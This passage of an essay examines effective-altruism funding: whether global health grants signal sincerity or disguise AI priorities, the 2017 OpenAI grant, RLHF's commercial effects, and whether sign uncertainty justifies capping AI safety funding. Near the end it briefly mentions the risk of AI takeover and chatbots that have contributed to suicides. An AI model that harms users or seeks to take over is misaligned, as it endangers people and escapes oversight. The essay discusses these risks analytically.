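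Karnofsky therefore did want health giving partly because it would make people more willing to trust a funder of AI work. It is less clear how much this affected the budget. The other board members mostly wanted the reserve as a guard against self-deception, which would be a reason to buy malaria nets even if nobody knew about it. The signalling argument was also about a reserve of roughly a tenth of the money, and health giving in 2026 is far larger than that.

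Reputation now plays a smaller part in Coefficient Giving's official reasoning. The organisation still says that working on several causes helps others see its consistent concern for helping people, but only in a passage on organisational resilience.

### How a costly signal differs from a disguise

A costly signal works because it costs less for people who have the quality it is meant to show. Suppose two donors each consider moving $100 million from AI work to malaria nets. One cares about poor people as well as AI, and thinks the nets would do as much good as $80 million of AI work, so the move costs her the equivalent of $20 million. The other cares only about AI and would lose the full $100 million. If a good reputation is worth $50 million to each of them, the first donor gains by buying nets and the second loses. Observers can then reasonably conclude that a donor who buys the nets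 cares about the poor.

The signal fails if a good reputation is worth too much. If it were worth $150 million, both donors would buy the nets, and observers would learn nothing about either. Health giving is therefore better evidence of good values when it is large compared with the value of the publicity it could earn. A donor who only wanted good publicity would probably give much less than $1 billion a year, because few casual observers would think ten times better of a $1 billion gift than of a $100 million one.

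A gift to global health may cost an AI-focused donor less than its full amount if AI safety has too few founders and grantmakers to use another $1 billion well this year. She still gives up the chance to save the money for later, but the gift is weaker evidence of her values than its size suggests.

Unlike a disguise, a costly signal can still work after the donor has explained it, because the gift costs the donor just as much. Karnofsky published his reasoning, which would be odd if the plan depended on secrecy. However, few of the casual observers he had in mind will have read a long essay on cause prioritisation, so publication is better evidence of his honesty than of what the public understood.

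Buying nets is evidence that a donor wants to help the poor, but it isn't evidence that her AI grants work. Even when donors are sincere, a reader who knows that GiveWell checks charities carefully may wrongly assume that the same donors have equally good evidence for their AI grants. This is the most persuasive part of Gleiberman's argument about a credibility bridge. Karnofsky did something to prevent the confusion when he gave Open Philanthropy its own name in 2014. Someone who wanted to benefit from GiveWell's reputation for evidence would have had good reason to keep the old name, GiveWell Labs.

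### Who might have been deceived

The AI work was never secret. The same 2016 essay that mentions the organisation's brand describes AI work as a long shot, and Open Philanthropy published several other posts that year, which Gleiberman cites, about why it was making AI a priority. She also points to a January 2013 board meeting at which Karnofsky said he had never believed that evidence was the only path to doing the most good. She finds this strange, given how GiveWell had built its reputation. But by then GiveWell had launched GiveWell Labs to look into unproven opportunities, and her source is GiveWell's own recording of the meeting.

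It is also hard to identify a donor the funder cheated. Most of the money belongs to Tuna and Moskovitz, who know where it goes. Someone who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation pays for nets, whatever the movement's leaders think about AI. The people who sleep under the nets benefit regardless of the funder's motives. At $4,500 per life, the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 would save about 220,000 lives, if the cost does not rise much at that scale.

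Recruits have a better complaint. Jan Kulveit joined the movement in 2016, when its public materials were largely about poverty, and learned at a conference that most of the core people thought the far future was more important. Kulveit agreed, but was uneasy that the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Sam Hilton, who used to organise local groups, suspected that an 80,000 Hours careers coach had a hidden agenda to push people towards AI. But another member, who joined because of GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept the arguments about existential risk, "never felt duped".

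A person can change causes for good reasons, as Tuna did when she came to feel the urgency of AI. Persuading a recruit to switch causes after they join is deceptive only if someone hid a fact that would have changed their decision to join, such as which careers the advisers would recommend.

### Whether people drawn in by poverty move to AI

The movement's own survey gives some support to the idea that concern about poverty leads people to AI. According to Gleiberman, the 2017 edition reported that newcomers typically began with poverty relief as their top cause and later branched out, and that AI seemed more appealing with time and exposure. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and main forum, described its outreach in the same period as a funnel, with a wide public at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom.

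If long-standing members favour AI more than newcomers do, some of them may have changed their minds, but the gap can also appear because supporters of other causes leave at higher rates. Suppose 100 people join, of whom 60 favour poverty relief, 20 AI and 20 something else. Over five years, 40 of the poverty group, 5 of the AI group and 10 of the others leave. AI supporters now make up 15 of the remaining 45 members, so their share has risen from 20% to 33% without anyone switching. Gleiberman notes that many people who resisted the focus on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018, so departures probably explain part of the difference.

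Personal accounts have a similar weakness, because the people who describe on a forum how they moved from malaria to AI are people who stayed. Their accounts show that the path exists, but not how many newcomers take it. A better survey would follow the same people for several years, including those who leave, and ask what they knew about the movement's priorities when they joined.

Even a high conversion rate would not explain the health budget. Introductory talks and books can use malaria as an example without anyone spending $1 billion on nets. From about 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism also shifted effort from attracting the general public to deepening the commitment of people already involved, which made poverty less useful for recruiting.

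### Political attacks on AI safety funders

If global health giving protects AI spending, it should have helped in September 2026. After several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, officials in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, counted organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation.

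Some of the coverage targeted the funders themselves. On the same day, Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, linked Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving to what critics call a coordinated campaign of AI doom. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the independence of groups that warn about AI. In October, Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleged that effective altruists had planned to use philanthropies, research groups and political action committees to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

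Years of malaria grants did not prevent the 2026 attacks. That counts against the idea that health giving protects a funder from criticism in general, but these opponents were always unlikely to be impressed by it. They object to regulation and to the influence of the people campaigning for it, and saving children from malaria addresses neither complaint. Academics, potential recruits and other philanthropists are more likely to care. When the priest Giles Fraser debated MacAskill in 2015, for example, he called him a saint before criticising his ideas. Nobody can know how the 2026 attacks would have gone against a funder that had only ever paid for AI work.

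AI risk funding may also depend less on the legitimacy of global health giving than it once did. Yudkowsky argued in 2015 that only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good, and that making AI part of the movement's public face would be a serious mistake. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Funders no longer have to talk about malaria to get a hearing on AI, although people who fear AI can still distrust the billionaires who fund campaigns about it.

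Coefficient Giving has since given more to health, and in one case it openly cited credibility as the reason. In October it promised equity to a malaria charity, which protects its AI policy work by removing a financial interest, but giving the shares to an unrelated museum would have done the same. Its much larger health commitment in November is harder to interpret. A suspicious reader could see it as an attempt to gain more protection from criticism after the attacks. But the big increase for 2026 came in July, before the attacks began, and a funder that had just seen its health giving fail to protect it might equally have decided to stop giving for that purpose.

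### What would support the strongest claim

A critic would need evidence of both intent and effect to show that Coefficient Giving uses health grants to deceive the public. Internal messages could establish intent if they showed staff setting the health budget by how much attention it would draw away from AI, or telling grantees to hide where their AI money came from. A remark that malaria grants are good for the organisation's image would not be enough, because Karnofsky has already said that in public.

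An experiment could measure the effect. Researchers could describe Coefficient Giving's AI grants to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group about its malaria grants, and ask both how much they trust the funder and how strong they think the evidence for its AI work is. If hearing about the malaria grants raised only trust in the donors' motives, that would be roughly what Karnofsky hoped for. If it also led people to believe that the AI grants had been tested like malaria nets, the health giving would be misleading them, even if no one intended it. Coefficient Giving could then correct the impression by stating how much weaker the evidence for its AI grants is wherever it presents the two together.

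## Whether AI safety funding might do harm and whether that justifies a cap

An AI safety grant backed by weak evidence could do harm, whereas an unused malaria net only wastes money. The grant could help companies build dangerous systems sooner, or give them a reputation for caution they haven't earned. Grantmakers use the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether a grant's overall effect is good or bad. This uncertainty might seem to justify capping AI's share of funding however large the estimated benefits, because a cap would limit the damage if the grants turned out to be harmful.

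### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, and took no equity. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant rested more on a partnership than on the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. But it also expected general support for OpenAI to do some good by itself, at a time when most of OpenAI's work went into advancing AI.

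Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017) soon criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counting it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted the deal for the endorsement as a safety project.

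Still, the grant's $10 million a year covered about a third of OpenAI's costs in 2017, when it spent roughly $32 million. Elon Musk, its best-known early donor, gave $38 million in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The grant looks tiny only beside the $13 billion that Microsoft invested between 2019 and 2023.

A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought it more likely that, without the grant, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. On this account, the grant delayed the commercialization that critics object to.

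Another commenter replied that frontier research is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. Thirty extra draws give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of success. For a laboratory that could already afford 130 draws, they raise the chance from 73% to 80%. The extra money therefore probably bought some progress, but less if OpenAI could have raised more elsewhere.

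The benefits are just as hard to establish. The first commenter said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns on the board, and that such influence is very difficult to trace. Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and she lost her seat.

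Critics conclude that Open Philanthropy paid for influence that failed when it mattered. Defenders point out that for a few days forecasters thought Altman might well stay out of OpenAI, and that the grant would look very different if he had. That is a fair defence of the 2017 decision, but OpenAI still got money and credibility, and the funder's lasting influence over it appears to be small.

### Safety research that improved products

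During the years of the grant, Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Christiano saw it as a step towards aligning more powerful systems, but OpenAI also used it to make ChatGPT. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as standard on current models and commercially valuable, because it makes them more helpful and less likely to insult people. The paper also notes that RLHF does not scale to sufficiently superhuman AI, the kind that worries longtermists most.

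In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic told Christiano that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and brought AI about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought people had underestimated what language models could do and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

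Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have slowed the arrival of artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money went more directly into general AI than most AI investment did. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks.

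Losing a few weeks is harmful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. But a loss of a few weeks is small enough that a good decade of safety research could easily outweigh it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who else would have done the work. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that no laboratory without ties to the same people had its own version. Both can be right, because one researcher or grant may have been easy to replace even if the safety community as a whole was not. A funder deciding on a single grant should care whether that work would happen anyway, but one that supplies most of a field's money has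 to consider what would happen without the whole community.

Christiano found a different argument for harm more persuasive, that people worried about safety helped train the language models in the first place.

### Competing laboratories and alarming warnings

Anthropic is the main example of a competing laboratory founded by people worried about safety. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 to start it. As *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* recounts, Dario Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art to study their safety problems, but should not race ahead or stir up hype. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

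Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors, along with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety. Tallinn has since argued that well-known founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would otherwise have funded Anthropic. That is very plausible, though Tallinn has an interest in believing it. Early backing from people known for their concern about AI may still have helped Anthropic recruit. These were also investments, so they are poor evidence about the effects of grants.

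Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Shared friends and ideas are good grounds for suspecting a conflict of interest, but they don't show how much Coefficient Giving hastens dangerous AI, especially since Google and OpenAI would have competed anyway.

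One well-documented case supports the claim that warnings about AI attracted investment. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk claims that promises of a "safer, more open course" than the technology giants would take persuaded him to donate, The Next Web reports. Fear of what others might build with AI therefore helped to fund a new laboratory. It is much harder to attribute Microsoft's billions to such warnings, because that money bought a stake in a company with a promising product.

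### Grants that probably reduced risk

The best recent evidence that AI safety funding does good is Redwood Research's work for OpenAI on the Hugging Face hack. Berger told Smith that this kind of capacity "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes for AI safety have had trouble keeping staff. He was defending his own grants, but few companies would pay to maintain an independent group like Redwood. OpenAI had another outside investigator, so the inquiry would have been weaker without Redwood but would still have happened.

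Training programmes are harder to assess. Coefficient Giving says that MATS graduates make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. The programme lowers risk if these graduates catch failures that others would have missed, but it could resemble RLHF if they mainly make products reliable enough to sell. They probably do some of both, and some would probably have entered the field without MATS.

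### What an uncertain sign does to the estimate

Suppose a grant does an amount of good V with probability p and an equal amount of harm otherwise. Its expected value is pV − (1 − p)V, or (2p − 1)V. At p = 0.55, the expected value is a tenth of V. The next table applies this formula to two estimates of how AI grants compare with global health grants when they work as intended. The estimate of 3.6 comes from the earlier calculation that counted only people alive today.

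| Chance that the grant does good | Part of its value that remains | AI grant first thought 100 times as good as health | AI grant first thought 3.6 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 90 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.55 | 10% | 10 times | 0.36 times |
| 0.505 | 1% | Equal | 0.036 times |
| 0.45 | −10% | Harmful | Harmful |

A longtermist who starts from 100 can think AI funding is only slightly more likely to help than harm and still prefer AI. Under Karnofsky's rule for diminishing returns, this funder, choosing only between AI and health, would cut AI's share from 99.9% to 96% at p = 0.55. A near-termist who starts from 3.6 would cut it from 86% to 19%. Sign uncertainty therefore matters a great deal when the causes are close, but it lowers the estimate for AI rather than capping AI's share.

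Multiplying a grant's estimated value by 2p − 1, where p is the chance that the grant helps, assumes that the possible harm is as large as the possible good. If the harm is twice as large, the grant needs a better than two in three chance of helping to be worth making. Some estimates also already average over grants that backfire, and a funder who multiplies these by 2p − 1 counts the harm twice.

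The risk that the whole portfolio does harm depends on whether the grants fail together. If a funder makes 100 equal grants, each with an independent 55% chance of helping, the chance that they do more harm than good overall is about 13%. If the grants all depend on one theory of how to make AI safe, and so succeed or fail together, that chance is 45%. The expected value is the same. A cautious funder therefore has a reason to back several approaches within AI, as Coefficient Giving says it does, whatever the size of the AI budget.

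### When nobody can name the probability

This assumes that staff can give a single number for p. If they can say only that it lies between 0.45 and 0.60, a grant is worth between −10% and +20% of V. For a cause first thought 100 times as good as health, a grant could do anywhere from 10 times as much harm as a health grant does good to 20 times as much good. The calculation then can't determine whether the grant is worth making. Using the midpoint would give an answer, but it would assume more knowledge of p than staff have.

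Greaves distinguished two versions of this problem in a 2016 paper on cluelessness. In simple cases, an act has countless unpredictable side effects, but we can ignore them because we have no reason to expect more bad ones than good ones. For example, helping someone across the road might delay a driver and change which children are born centuries from now. In complex cases, we have some reasons to expect an act's unforeseeable effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. AI safety grants fit the complex case well, because they may help researchers find a solution or help companies sell a more dangerous product.

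In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that many of the consequences that matter have never occurred to us, so we cannot assign them probabilities. DiGiovanni adds that intuition helps little, because our evidence about what shapes the far future is extremely weak and people keep discovering considerations that reverse earlier conclusions. DiGiovanni therefore replaces ordinary expected value with a version that allows for outcomes nobody has thought of. This version gives each strategy a range of values, and the ranges overlap because so little constrains how one values the unknown outcomes. Someone who cares equally about all consequences therefore can't say that one strategy is better than another.

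DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument in *Cluelessness* and invited critics to reply. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that nobody can say where our understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. The sign calculation has the same difficulty. Every value of p from 0.51 to 0.60 favours the grant, but a range of 0.49 to 0.60 leaves the decision open, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would settle which range a grantmaker should use. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* proposes beginning with the reasons for and against a particular action instead of its effect on the total welfare of the universe. This is closer to how staff choose grants, but a funder who chose AI because of the size of the far future still faces unknown effects.

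### Whether global health escapes the problem

Unawareness is a poor argument for moving money from AI safety to malaria, because saving children also has long-run effects that nobody can foresee. The survivors grow up, work, eat meat and have children. Thorstad notes a broad consensus that health and anti-poverty work contributes to economic development. Faster growth could make societies better at managing dangerous technology, or it could make that technology arrive sooner. If DiGiovanni is right, an impartial funder has no more reason to fund bed nets than AI safety.

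One response is bracketing, or setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding by the rest. This favours bed nets, since they clearly help particular children, whatever their long-run effects. But the result depends on how one groups the effects, and it isn't obvious that any grouping is the right one. An AI safety grant might also clearly help some people, such as those an AI system would have harmed if it had been tested less well.

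The doubt about bed nets, however, is mostly about distant side effects, since trials have measured the intended effect. With AI, even the intended effect has an uncertain sign, because a grant might raise the chance of a catastrophe within the next decade. A near-termist who ignores everything after 2076 therefore avoids most of the uncertainty about nets but much less of the uncertainty about AI. That gives near-termists a good reason to be stricter with AI grants, but longtermists can't use it without giving up their concern for the distant future.

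### What else a cap requires

Aversion to ambiguity, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, could justify a cap. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black than on one with an unknown mixture. Thorstad lists this preference among the premises someone might add to resist spending on existential risk, but warns that resisting it this way is hard for anyone who accepts the longtermists' enormous numbers.

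That warning is less serious when a grant can do harm, because larger stakes make the harm larger too. The table shows AI's share under two cautious rules, again for a funder choosing between health grants and AI grants initially estimated to be 100 times as good. It assumes that returns do not diminish in either cause. One rule picks the split with the best worst case. The other, applied earlier to causes that could do no harm, picks the split with the smallest worst-case regret.

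| Range for p | AI's value, as a multiple of health | AI's share, best worst case | AI's share, smallest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.60 | 2 to 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.49 to 0.60 | −2 to 20 | 0% | 86% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | −10 to 20 | 0% | 63% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | −20 to 20 | 0% | 48% |

The first rule produces a ban as soon as harm is possible, which is stricter than most advocates of a cap want. The smallest-regret rule does produce a cap. If p ranges from 0.45 to 0.60, AI's share never exceeds two thirds, even if AI work is a million times as important as health. This is probably the best formal argument for capping AI's share because of sign uncertainty. But the cap depends entirely on the endpoints for p, which nobody knows how to set, and a funder who maximises expected value has no reason to adopt the rule.

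A cap could also be justified if harm grows faster than one funder's budget. Suppose a funder's AI grants do 10 units of good for each billion dollars spent per year, and harm equal to twice the square of that annual spending in billions. Net good then peaks at $2.5 billion, and at $5 billion the harm cancels the good. The peak would not move if AI mattered 1,000 times more, because the good and the harm would grow by the same factor. Harm could plausibly grow this way, because when one organisation pays for most of a field, its mistakes spread to more groups and fewer people can safely point them out. In its explanation of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy worried that a grantee who depended on it too heavily would be accountable mainly to it. However, nobody has measured how quickly such harms grow, and they would justify a dollar limit on one funder, which would still let other funders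 expand the field.

Having more funders brings the danger that Lewars acknowledged, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The project then has a 10% chance of getting money if there is one funder, 41% if there are five who judge independently, and 79% if there are fifteen. A cap on Coefficient Giving that pushed AI safety towards many smaller funders could therefore make harmful grants more likely. The usual remedies are for funders to share information and to hold back when most of the others would refuse. These remedies apply to particular risky projects and offer little guidance on total funding.

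### Choosing safer grants instead

A funder worried about doing harm can choose projects that are more likely to help. Suppose one project has a 55% chance of helping, and another has a 75% chance but would do only a third as much good. If each project would otherwise do as much harm as it could have done good, the second has about 1.7 times the expected value of the first.

Some research proposals take the possible harms of safety work into account. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that follows instructions more closely also does so for malicious users. It calls for "worst-case AI safety", meaning methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving users finer control over the system's behaviour. It also suggests that technical papers briefly assess how others might misuse their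 results. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but opposes halting alignment research because badly aligned chatbots have already contributed to suicides and more autonomous systems could do far more damage.

The history of RLHF suggests that staff should also ask whether AI companies would pay for the work anyway because it improves their products. If they would, the grant probably does little except make the work happen sooner, which may itself be harmful. Investigating accidents, testing systems independently and securing model weights against theft look better by this standard, but they still carry some risk, because better safeguards may persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

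DiGiovanni would doubt that anyone can tell which grants are safer in the long run, but that doubt applies at least as much to whether a smaller AI budget is safer. Choosing among grants also prevents foreseeable harms more directly than a cap does. A strict limit on AI spending in 2017 would probably not have stopped the OpenAI grant, which Open Philanthropy rated so highly that it gave OpenAI more than all its other AI safety grantees combined. The limit would more likely have cut the smaller grants to other groups.
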